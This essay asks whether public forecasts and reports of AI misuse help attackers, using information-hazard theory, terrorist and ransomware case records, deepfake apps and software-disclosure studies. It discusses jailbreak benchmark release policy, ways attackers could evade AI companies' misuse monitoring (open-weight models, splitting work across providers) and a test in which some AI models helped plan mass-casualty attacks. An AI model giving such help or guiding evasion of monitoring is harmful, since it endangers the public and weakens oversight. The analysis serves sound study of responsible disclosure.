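# Whether public forecasts of specific AI misuse routes help attackers

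## What AI misuse forecasts publish and how that could help an attacker

AI laboratories, governments and research groups regularly publish forecasts of how people will use AI to cause harm. A *misuse route* is a specific way of using AI to cause harm, such as cloning someone's voice to commit fraud. It is described by its method, its target or the weakness it exploits. A *misuse forecast* is a public statement of how likely, harmful or hard to stop a misuse route is.

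Publishers write misuse forecasts for banks, software companies, police forces and regulators, which face more possible threats than they can prepare for. Attackers can read the forecasts too, and a page that helps a bank decide which fraud to guard against could also help a fraudster choose one to attempt. Specialists disagree about how often that happens and whether it outweighs the benefit to the bank.

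Most of the material comes in four kinds. A risk ranking lists threats in order of concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) is an example, based on a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. A red-team summary gives the results of a *red-team test*, an authorised attempt to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail or assist harm. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes getting workable attack plans from four widely used chatbots. A threat report describes misuse that a company has already detected, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does for seven areas of harm. A probability forecast estimates the chance of a future event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62%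 chance that AI would drive an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion before the end of 2050.

Threat reports describe what has already happened, so they are forecasts only in a loose sense. They are included here because readers use them to judge what attackers will try next.

### Five things an attacker could take

An attacker could learn several different things from a publication of this kind. An example helps to distinguish them, though the firm and figures in it are invented. Suppose a security firm tests banks that verify telephone customers partly by voice. The firm plays cloned voices over the phone and publishes a summary of the results.

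| What the attacker takes | Where it appears in the imaginary summary |
|---|---|
| The idea of a route | "A cloned voice could pass a bank's telephone identity check." |
| A reason to prefer it to others | "Of the ten kinds of AI-assisted fraud we compared, this one pays best for the effort." |
| Confidence that it works | "Cloned voices passed in 30 of our 50 test calls." |
| Instructions | An appendix with the software, the settings and the script for the call |
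| Knowledge that a defence is thin | "Most small banks make no second check once the voice matches." |

A careful publisher would readily cut the appendix. An ordinary summary would still include the other four items, whose value varies from person to person. The bare idea is worth almost nothing by now, since anyone who follows the news has heard of voice cloning. Confidence that the method works is worth more than it may seem, because fraudsters have to spend money up front to obtain recordings and recruit people to receive the stolen funds. A gang that only half believes in a method may not spend that money, and a pass rate of 30 in 50 lets it work out whether the fraud would be profitable.

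The sentence about small banks is the awkward one because it more or less gives a fraudster a list of targets, yet it is also the sentence that small banks most need to read. It helps both the fraudster and the banks until those banks start calling customers back on a known number, after which it is no longer useful to the fraudster.

Publications vary widely in how much of this they contain. University College London's announcement of a crime study, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), reported that experts had put fake audio and video at the top of a list of AI-enabled crimes. The experts ranked the crimes by harm, criminal profit, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop. A fraudster would use the same criteria, apart from harm. The ranking contains no instructions, but it gives a reader a reason to prefer fake audio and some indication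 that defences against it are weak.

MIT's 2026 expert survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offers a fraudster much less. The experts rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to fraud and scams, but criminals already know that banks hold money. The study also defined vulnerability as a combination of how much people depend on or deal with AI systems and how badly they would suffer if the harm occurred, so a high score doesn't show that defences are poor. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Many respondents named deepfakes among the causes. This might encourage someone already inclined to try deepfakes, but it probably wouldn't change what he does in other ways.

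### Bostrom's classification of information hazards

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper classifies these hazards by the form in which the information travels and by the kind of harm it does. Classified by harm, misuse forecasts fall mostly under what Bostrom called enemy hazard, where an opponent who obtains the information becomes stronger and so more threatening. Three of his six forms of information are also relevant here.

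A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He added that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to copy it and succeed.

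An *attention hazard* is an information hazard in which pointing to known facts makes them more dangerous. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, so adversaries face "a vast search task" in finding the one most likely to serve their ends. On this view, anyone who draws an adversary's attention to a few especially potent ones shortens the search, even if every fact is already in print. For instance, if defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders concentrate on the worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

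Suppose a gang can try one fraud method a month and has twenty candidates, only one of which pays. If the gang tries them in random order, it takes 10.5 months on average to find that one. If a ranking puts three methods at the top and the paying one is among them, the average falls to 2 months. If the ranking is wrong, the gang spends three months on the top three before starting on the other seventeen, and the average rises to 12 months. A ranking that is right half the time therefore cuts the expected search from 10.5 months to 7, but it saves no time for a gang that already knows which method pays.

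The five pieces of information in the voice-cloning case fit Bostrom's forms fairly well. The appendix of instructions is a data hazard. The idea of the route is an idea hazard, and so is the pass rate, since it shows that the route can work. The comparison with other frauds is an attention hazard. The sentence about small banks is an attention hazard if anyone can discover the missing check by calling a bank, or a data hazard if only the testers know about it.

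Bostrom's remaining forms are template hazard (giving others a model to copy), signalling hazard (revealing something about the sender) and evocation hazard (producing a state of mind through vivid description). They matter less here, though a detailed case study of a successful gang could plausibly serve as a template.

His definition covers only true information, which limits its use for forecasts, because nobody knows whether a forecast is true when it is published. A mistaken forecast can still steer attackers, either towards a route that fails or towards one that nobody had thought worth defending.

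Bostrom catalogued these hazards without estimating how common or serious they are. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

### How AI developers have taken up the term

AI companies have since adopted the phrase "information hazard" in their working documents. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list information hazards among the limitations and risks of having outside experts attack a model. They write that exposing a little-known *jailbreak*, a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards, can speed up misuse, and they recommend control of information, strict access rules and responsible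 disclosure. The risk in their example depends on the jailbreak being little known, which makes it a data or idea hazard. The example doesn't cover how to handle a summary that contains nothing new but points to the technique that works best.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing that problem in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The benchmark, from a consortium that builds standard tests for AI systems, measures how often known jailbreaks succeed. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may show adversaries which systems are vulnerable and which classes of attack are effective. They propose asking whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Even a ranking with no further detail could materially reduce that effort by shortening an attacker's search.

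They published results by category of attack, pooled across the eight systems they tested. This is *aggregated release*, which means publishing totals, categories or ranges instead of individual findings. They reserved the attack prompts for authorised auditors and researchers. This is *restricted release*, in which only approved readers get the full finding.

Not every developer has stated a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to publish its evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards". The graders wanted the company to set more detailed criteria for redaction in advance instead of deciding case by case.

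### Whether attackers already know

Two claims pull against each other in nearly every argument about publishing such findings.

One argument for publishing is that attackers already know what a forecast would tell them. People who mean to do serious harm study their methods and targets, and anyone able to exploit a finding could usually have made it themselves. Keeping a finding private delays them only briefly because of *rediscovery*, in which someone else independently finds the same weakness while it is still private. Defenders have other work and may never look for the weakness, so if nobody publishes it, they may not learn about something attackers already understand.

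The other view is that attackers are often uninformed. Many have little skill or time and no clear idea which of a hundred methods is worth trying, so a free ranking by experts helps them choose.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest when each claim holds. If the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, publishers can share easily discovered hazards widely, because defenders may benefit and the attackers probably know about them already or soon will. If the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, publicising even an easily discovered hazard can be risky, because many of them would never discover it on their own. Voice cloning attracts both groups. An organised fraud ring learns nothing from the firm's summary, but an opportunist might learn a good deal.

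In 2013 two papers described a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins reportedly could not neutralise. The researchers withheld the genetic sequence for fear of misuse, which also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins, so secrecy had made the threat harder to assess. However, the case supports sharing with other experts more than publishing to everyone, because giving a few more laboratories access exposed the problem.

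However, Lewis and colleagues report that Japan took the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and developed its own. They also report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. They give each case only part of a sentence, so neither is strong evidence alone. But Japan was a state with its own scientists, not an unskilled attacker. If the account is right, even a sophisticated adversary can know that a route exists and have no reason to prefer it until its enemies give it one. Attackers may therefore already know about a route but not how it ranks against others.

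Even a new and accurate insight may not help an attacker who lacks something else the attack requires. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle whose hardest-to-find pieces are the most hazardous to share. For example, a fraudster who has voice-cloning software and a target, but nobody to receive the money, gains little from another warning about cloned voices.

### Questions for a publisher

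None of this settles whether to publish a given finding. Someone who has to decide needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Do attackers read public warnings, and do they use what they read?
2. What happened to attacks after researchers made software flaws public?
3. How have governments handled terrorism risk assessments, which also rank targets and methods?
4. Do defenders act on what they read?
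5. With both effects counted, does publication raise or lower the expected harm?
6. How much detail should the public version contain, and would aggregated release be enough?
7. Could a reader work out what the publisher left out?
8. When should the finding appear? *Delayed release* means publishing after a fixed period or once a defence is in place. *Coordinated disclosure*, a practice from software security, means telling those who can fix a flaw first and publishing it later.
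9. Who should see the full version under restricted release, and who decides?

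## Checking whether attackers read public warnings and use them

Attackers rarely explain where they got an idea, so most claims that a warning helped them are guesses. The most direct evidence is an attacker's own record, such as a private message or a chat log. In the imaginary test of banks' voice checks, a gang leader might message a colleague to suggest trying cloned voices because they passed the checks in 30 of 50 calls. Private messages are more credible than boasts or courtroom statements because the writer isn't addressing the public or a judge. The writer may still be wrong about his reasons or be trying to persuade the colleague.

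A change in attackers' behaviour after publication is weaker evidence of motive, but it can cover many attackers at once. If voice fraud against small banks doubled in the month after the firm's summary came out, people would reasonably suspect the summary, but cheaper software might have raised fraud that month anyway. Software security has the best data of this kind, because companies count attacks on a flaw before and after it becomes public.

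Investigators have most trouble establishing what an attacker would have done without the warning. If a gang tries voice cloning in January after reading a warning about it, the gang may have gained only two months on a plan to try it in March, or it may have gained a new method when it would otherwise have stuck with forged cheques. To tell which, an investigator needs a comparison, such as similar banks that the warning didn't cover or records of what the gang was planning before it read the warning. Without a comparison, an investigator who can prove that the gang read the warning still knows little about how much harm the warning did.

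### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

The best-known record is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. According to ArtsJournal (2004), it survived because a thief stole two computers from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell in November 2001, and a Wall Street Journal reporter who needed a replacement machine bought them for $1,100. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official confirmed al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer.

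René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce part of the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri told Atif that he had read most of a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, had repeatedly voiced concern that people could make such weapons simply, from easily available materials. He added that the weapons were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He recommended finding a specialist and attached a list of Western books and journal articles. Zawahiri and Atif started the programme the next month.

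This is strong evidence of an attention hazard. Zawahiri was writing privately to a senior colleague, he named his enemies' public worries as the source, and action followed within weeks. But he was also arguing for the programme, and his enemies' fear of the weapon helped his case, so he may have overstated how much the warnings influenced him.

Zawahiri named nobody, so it is less certain which warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest those of William Cohen, then US defence secretary, who went on television in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, makes the connection more firmly. He calls Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated and argues that inflated warnings in those years aroused interest in biological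 weapons among the wrong audiences. Zawahiri's word "repeatedly" fits a series of statements better than a single broadcast.

George Tenet, the CIA director when US forces invaded Afghanistan, gave a different origin for al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. He wrote in his memoir that it began after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be right, because the Tokyo attack helped to alarm American officials about such weapons, and Zawahiri may have learned from it partly through their warnings. Leitenberg reports that al-Qaeda seems to have begun by trying to make a nerve gas, which fits the Tokyo attack at least as well as it fits Cohen's warning with the bag of sugar.

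Al-Qaeda wanted such weapons before the message. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) traces al-Qaeda's weapons work to a longstanding ambition. Leitenberg dates the biological effort from 1997 or 1998, and another Combating Terrorism Center article says only that the group stepped up its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996. Al-Qaeda would therefore probably have sought some such weapon without any American warnings, though the warnings may have influenced which one it chose and how soon it started.

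Most of the other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda had very little capability, and the message proves nothing either way. The programme's initial budget was between $2,000 and $4,000. After several months Zawahiri dismissed the early work as "wasted effort and money" (quoted by Leitenberg). His specialist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, was a Pakistani microbiologist who went to Europe to look for a strain of anthrax that causes disease and for vaccines to protect the staff. Rauf wrote back that he could get neither and complained about the shortage of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Rauf's successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar, which al-Qaeda abandoned after the American-led invasion in October 2001. Leitenberg concludes that the only anthrax available to the group in Afghanistan was a vaccine strain.

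In 2005 a presidential commission judged al-Qaeda's programme more advanced than analysts had thought. It cited reporting that the group had isolated cultures of "Agent X", which Leitenberg takes to be anthrax, but admitted doubts about the reliability of that reporting. Leitenberg found no sign of a successful culture in the declassified papers.

On the available evidence, American warnings helped to interest al-Qaeda in a weapon it could not make. They also misled the group about how easy the work would be. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, killed only 13 people in its sarin attack on a crowded subway, as Peter Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel (2026). The warnings did little good by luring al-Qaeda into a dead end, because the few thousand dollars and couple of recruits it put into the project can't have taken much away from its other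 plans.

The next group may not fail in the same way. Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped earlier terrorists. He cites a test published in July 2026 in which about a third of 27 AI models gave real help with making or planning a mass-casualty attack. Public attention to a weapon matters more once a reader can get the expertise that al-Qaeda lacked.

### What Conti's members read about themselves

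Professional criminals also follow what people publish about them. Conti was a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that encrypted organisations' data and demanded payment to restore it. According to Check Point Research, an anonymous account, allegedly run by a Ukrainian security researcher, released hundreds of thousands of Conti's internal messages in February 2022, just after the gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

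The Intercept (2022) reviewed the latest month of messages and found that the gang was preoccupied with Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. One member joked about sending him their correspondence. Another said he kept his chat accounts separate so that nobody could link them, and called this "krebs level" security. The phrase suggests that he thought of Krebs as the person he had to hide from.

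Flores, Huq and colleagues at Trend Micro, a security company, make a stronger claim in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* They write that the leaked messages contain several discussions of public security posts, and that attackers often learn about defenders' techniques from such posts, but they quote no examples. Trend Micro publishes such posts itself, so it has more reason to play down the danger than to exaggerate it.

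In one clear case, Conti's leader turned to public material, but it was working malware rather than a warning. The threat intelligence firm KELA (2022) found that while the gang was developing its ransomware, he suggested that a colleague use online samples of another program, Ryuk. Such samples are much closer to the appendix of instructions in the voice-cloning example than to a ranking or a forecast.

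Conti also reacted to attention. A week before the leak, staff learned that the boss had apparently decided to lie low because of "close attention to the company from the outside". The announcement didn't specify whether this attention came from journalists, researchers or the police. Within days of the leak, a member wiped the gang's servers. Conti set up new ones and was soon attacking new victims, according to Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground*.

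None of these messages shows Conti choosing a victim or a method because a report had pointed it out. That isn't surprising for a gang that extorted at least $180 million in 2021. It already knew which methods made money, and the useful thing it could learn from publications was how much outsiders knew about it.

### DeepNude and its successors

Opportunists are different, and the best-documented case is DeepNude, a program that used AI to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Samantha Cole wrote about it in late June 2019 for Motherboard, the technology site of Vice. Within 24 hours the extra traffic had knocked DeepNude's website offline. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) report June totals of 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users, and they think most of this activity probably fell within those 24 hours.

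The totals come from DeepNude itself, and Ajder and colleagues give no daily counts to support their estimate of the timing. They say the website opened on 23 June, four days before Cole's article, but the creators said they had launched the program several months earlier, according to AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). If the earlier launch is right, more of June's visits may have come before the coverage. AFP also mentions articles in the Washington Post and elsewhere, so the surge can't all be attributed to Motherboard. Traffic certainly surged, since the site crashed under it, but the half a million visits don't measure the effect of one article.

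The Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) recounts critics' complaints that Cole had made an obscure, harmful program go viral. Cole had expected her coverage to make technology companies act, and it did. The creators withdrew the program a day later, and GitHub and Discord, which had hosted copies, moved to ban it. But other people repackaged the software and shared it, and two new services opened, charging from $1 a photograph. In July the creators put the original up for sale at $30,000 and found an anonymous buyer.

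Many of those users would probably have found something similar before long. Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% of them were pornographic. According to the technology site Input, an app that put people's faces into pornographic videos drew an estimated 6.7 million visitors in a month before MIT Technology Review wrote about it. The magazine withheld the app's name to avoid sending it more traffic, and the app went offline the next day. This is only one case, but it suggests that a publisher can sometimes get a harmful tool removed without advertising it.

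The trade has grown much larger since. By 2020 a free bot on Telegram had produced fake nudes of tens of thousands of women, according to ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women*. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that such services might be earning up to $36 million a year. In October 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could reach 135 apps that could make such images, although both companies' stores blocked searches for "deepnude". Apple tightened its rules three days after the investigators contacted it.

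A European Union ban on AI nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited sites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, about seventy times DeepNude's total for June 2019. With demand on that scale, the trade would almost certainly exist without the 2019 coverage, though the coverage may have made it start sooner. Mantzarlis refers to the sites by code in the public article to avoid giving them more publicity.

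The DeepNude case is also imperfect evidence of what a forecast would do. Cole named a finished product that anyone could download the same day. A forecast that ranked fake nudes high on a list of AI harms would leave readers to find a tool themselves, and some would not try.

### Learning how to avoid detection

Threat reports often explain how investigators caught someone. If an AI company announces that it spotted a fraud ring from the ring's conversations with a chatbot, other rings learn that the company checks conversations. They can then move the work elsewhere and continue the same fraud against the same victims.

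An attacker could also use a report to impersonate another group. Flores and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant Trend Micro's published analysis of an espionage toolkit and asked it to recreate the toolkit. The code resembled the parts of the original that the analysis described, but someone with technical skill would have had to finish it. Investigators who identify groups mainly by their methods could then blame the wrong one. The experiment shows that a reader could use a detailed report this way, but it doesn't show that any criminal has. Flores and colleagues still think companies should publish such reports, but want them to test first how attackers might use an AI model to exploit the descriptions.

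*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a 2026 Substack essay, considers how attackers might move out of view. AI companies' logs give the clearest view of how attackers use AI, but they cover only models that run on the companies' servers. Attackers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which leaves no company log. They can also split the work of an attack among several companies' models so that each company sees only part of it, and move their discussions from public forums to private channels.

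The essay predicts that attackers will leave the companies' services if downloadable models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards get too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. An attacker could leave for any of these reasons without having read a threat report. If attackers do disappear from view, it will be hard to tell how much publication contributed.

Misuse figures are hard to interpret after a public report. Suppose a company publishes its detection method and then finds half as much misuse in the following quarter. The report may have deterred attackers, or they may have used it to avoid detection. The company can't tell which from its own logs, so it would need outside evidence, such as reports from victims.

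### Why records favour the attackers who were caught

Investigators mostly read records that attackers have lost control of. Skilled attackers lose control of their records less often, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that they rarely discuss their methods on the forums that researchers monitor. The available records therefore overrepresent careless and unlucky groups.

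Uneven access to attackers' records can make the use of public reports look rarer or more common than it is. For example, if there were 80 unskilled criminal groups and 20 skilled ones, investigators might obtain the records of 32 unskilled groups and only one skilled group.

| Who uses public reports | Share of all 100 groups | Share of the 33 groups with surviving records |
|---|---|---|
| Every skilled group and a quarter of the unskilled | 40% | 27% |
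| No skilled group and three quarters of the unskilled | 60% | 73% |

The surviving records understate how much attackers use public reports if skilled groups read them to stay hidden, and overstate it if the reports mainly help beginners find ideas. Nobody knows how common each use is, so there is no simple correction.

Even a large collection of documents can lack the relevant information. Nelly Lahoud, who studied about 6,000 Arabic pages of bin Laden's papers, explained in the Hoover Institution's *The Caravan Notebook* that, for security reasons, his circle avoided discussing how it sent messages. She found only one page that described the method. Conti's logs are also incomplete because the leak apparently covered only some chat rooms, and most of the recent messages came from a room for general talk. Researchers could search either collection for lessons about avoiding detection and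 find nothing because the members were careful about what they wrote down.

### Evidence on AI misuse reports from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently learned a good deal about how offenders use AI, but much less about what first led them to it. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. According to Bergen's CTC Sentinel article, they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State, already an ally of the group, had taught them how in person.

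Dupont and colleagues analysed criminals' online conversations from the first seven months of 2025. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that the criminals debated which AI models to adopt and were generally sceptical that AI was useful for cyberattacks, but cautions that these findings are probably out of date.

Neither summary mentions an offender who cited a public report on AI misuse, whether a ranking, a red-team summary or a company's threat report. Flores and colleagues don't identify one either, although they are confident that attackers read security blogs. Such offenders may well appear in chats that nobody has leaked. Interviewers could look for them by asking people like Juelich's former militants where they first heard that AI could help with an attack.

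## What happened to attacks after software flaws were made public

Attack counts from software security can fill part of this gap. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider misuse the program. The company that makes the program, called the *vendor*, can usually fix the flaw with a *patch*, but many AI misuse routes have no comparable fix. *Exploit code* is a program that uses the flaw to attack. It corresponds to the appendix of instructions in the voice-cloning example, and a bare announcement that a flaw exists corresponds to the idea of the route.

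### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of *full disclosure* want researchers to publish every detail of a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. They argue that vendors neglect flaws their customers don't know about, and that publicity forces vendors to act. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites an earlier study which found that early disclosure did lead vendors to patch sooner. According to *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013), supporters also count on an increase in attacks to give vendors a reason to hurry.

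Opponents of disclosing flaws before a patch exists argue that users can do little to protect themselves until then. Many of them favour coordinated disclosure, usually with publication once the patch is ready. A few people would publish nothing. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2004 that finding and disclosing flaws improves software too little to be worthwhile. Settling the dispute requires knowing how many attacks publication adds and how much sooner it leads vendors and users to make repairs. Researchers have learned more about the attacks than about the repairs.

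### Attacks before and after publication, 2002 to 2003

Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, which are internet-connected computers with no legitimate use, so any traffic reaching them is suspect. They recorded the traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They then searched it for patterns of attacks on 328 flaws that they had picked at random from a public database. In each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. They could study attacks on secret flaws by searching the recorded traffic after those flaws became public.

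On average, a honeypot received 0.55 attacks a day on a secret flaw, 0.45 on a published one and 0.07 on a patched one. These averages are a poor guide to the effect of publication because the published and patched flaws were mostly two to three years old, while the secret ones were new. The researchers therefore compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next. They concluded that publishing a secret flaw increased attacks by 0.74 a day and that patching an already public flaw reduced them by 0.48 a day.

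Both figures appear to come from an arithmetic error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day and patching a known flaw makes almost no difference. The 0.25 figure depends on a single interval early in the study, when attacks on secret flaws happened to drop from 2.38 a day to 0.11.

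The researchers put more trust in a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time. In that analysis, publication is associated with 0.11 more attacks a day, and a later patch with another 0.17. When they added the time since publication and since the patch, attacks on an initially secret flaw rose slowly as publication approached, jumped when it was published and fell afterwards. In their simulation of a typical flaw, the jump was only from about 5 attacks a day to 5.2.

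Attacks fell after publication, but from a peak that publication itself produced, so the fall doesn't prove that publishing protects people. Users may have taken precautions, but attackers may also have moved on to newer flaws, and the honeypot data fit either explanation.

When a patch was the first public sign of a secret flaw, attacks spiked and then declined. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was made public if a patch came out at the same time, and 40 days if it didn't. Arora and colleagues point out that attackers would gain little from studying a patch unless they expected many users to be slow in installing it. Similarly, if a large bank announced that it would no longer rely on voice checks, fraudsters might turn to using voice cloning against the banks that still did.

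The study is small and old. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, and automatic updates have since changed how quickly users get patches. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. They record attempts whether or not they would succeed against a real target, so a rise in attacks needn't mean a rise in damage. I put little weight on the exact figures.

### Flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them

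Bilge and Dumitras looked for *zero-day attacks*, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. They had records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec security software, including the files users had downloaded since February 2008. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws made public by 2011 and looked up when each file had first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was made public, attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

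"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were made public. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to such attacks. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. The true average is probably longer, because the records don't go back before 2008. These findings support the argument made by supporters of publication that attackers sometimes know about a weakness long before defenders do.

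Most of these attacks were narrow, however, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of new malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, an increase Bilge and Dumitras describe as up to 100,000 times. A few attackers had known about each flaw, and many more apparently started using it once it was public.

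Harm probably increased by much less than 100,000 times. That figure measures the increase in distinct files, and attackers often repackage one program many times so that antivirus software won't recognise it. Disclosure gives them a reason to do this, because antivirus companies then start blocking the old files. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. Their method would also miss any early file that stopped circulating before Symantec learned to detect it, so it understates activity before disclosure.

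Bilge and Dumitras had no comparable flaws that stayed secret, so they couldn't tell how far attacks would have spread without disclosure. Some of the 18 flaws may have become public because attackers had started using them more widely. Counting files also doesn't measure what secrecy is worth to an attacker. Bilge and Dumitras report that buyers sometimes pay for an unknown flaw in instalments, which stop if the vendor patches it. These buyers expect disclosure to destroy most of the flaw's value to them, even if many less skilled attackers then start using it.

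*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* has a better comparison for judging how to publish, between flaws made public through full disclosure and flaws released through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them across more targets, but the total number of attacks stayed the same. The effect was greater when many other flaws came out at the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. Researchers may choose full disclosure for certain flaws, such as those the vendor has ignored, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Since both groups became public, the comparison also can't show what would have happened if nobody had published.

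### Published exploit code and the volume of attacks

Kenna Security, a company that helps organisations decide which flaws to patch first, paid the Cyentia Institute to analyse a much larger set of data. The institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) followed the 473 flaws, out of more than 18,000 published in 2019, that attackers were known to have used. For three quarters of the 473, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected an attack within six months.

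Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) extended the analysis to nearly 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Attackers had used 3.7% of them, and about a third of those had public exploit code. The flaws with public code had nearly 15 times the attack activity of the others, across six times as many organisations. The 15-fold figure comes from this later, larger set, though it is sometimes attributed to the 473 flaws.

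Both volumes also found that attacks ran earlier when the code came out before the patch, by an average of 47 days in Volume 6 and 98 days in Volume 7. The two averages differ largely because Cyentia followed the attacks for different lengths of time.

Each figure is the average gap between two curves that show what share of attacks had happened by a given date. For example, attacks might reach 20% of their eventual total after one month when code comes first and two months when the patch comes first, and reach 60% after six and twelve months respectively. The gap would then be one month at 20% and six months at 60%, so the average gap grows as a study covers more time. Volume 6 charted about a year of attacks after the patch and Volume 7 charted two years. Cyentia warns readers not to make too much of the difference.

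Cyentia's calculation compared attacks with other attacks and didn't include the speed of repair. Neither figure measures the delay before the first attack or attackers' lead over defenders. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, however, described the 98 days as a period when attackers reach more machines than defenders can protect.

Cyentia separately found that organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. It concluded that early exploit code doesn't help defenders. But it counted from the flaw's publication, so some of the extra ten days may have been spent waiting for the vendor to release a patch. Volume 6 counted from the patch's release and also found slower repair when code came first, so waiting may not fully explain the difference.

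Supporters of full disclosure argue mainly that publicity makes vendors write patches sooner. Cyentia's repair times also don't test that claim, because they measure how quickly customers installed the patches.

### Why the same flaws attract code and attacks

Researchers prefer to write code for flaws that are easy to exploit or give control of important systems, and attackers prefer those flaws for the same reasons. The 15-fold difference therefore doesn't mean that publishing code multiplies attacks by 15. A hypothetical example shows how large a difference this shared preference can produce even when the code has no effect.

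| | Attractive flaws | Unattractive flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 100 | 900 |
| Attacks on each, with or without public code | 200 | 5 |
| Flaws with public code | 90 | 90 |

In this example, flaws with public code receive an average of 102.5 attacks, nearly 14 times the average of 7.4 for flaws without it. Real attackers surely make some use of public code, but the comparison can't show how much.

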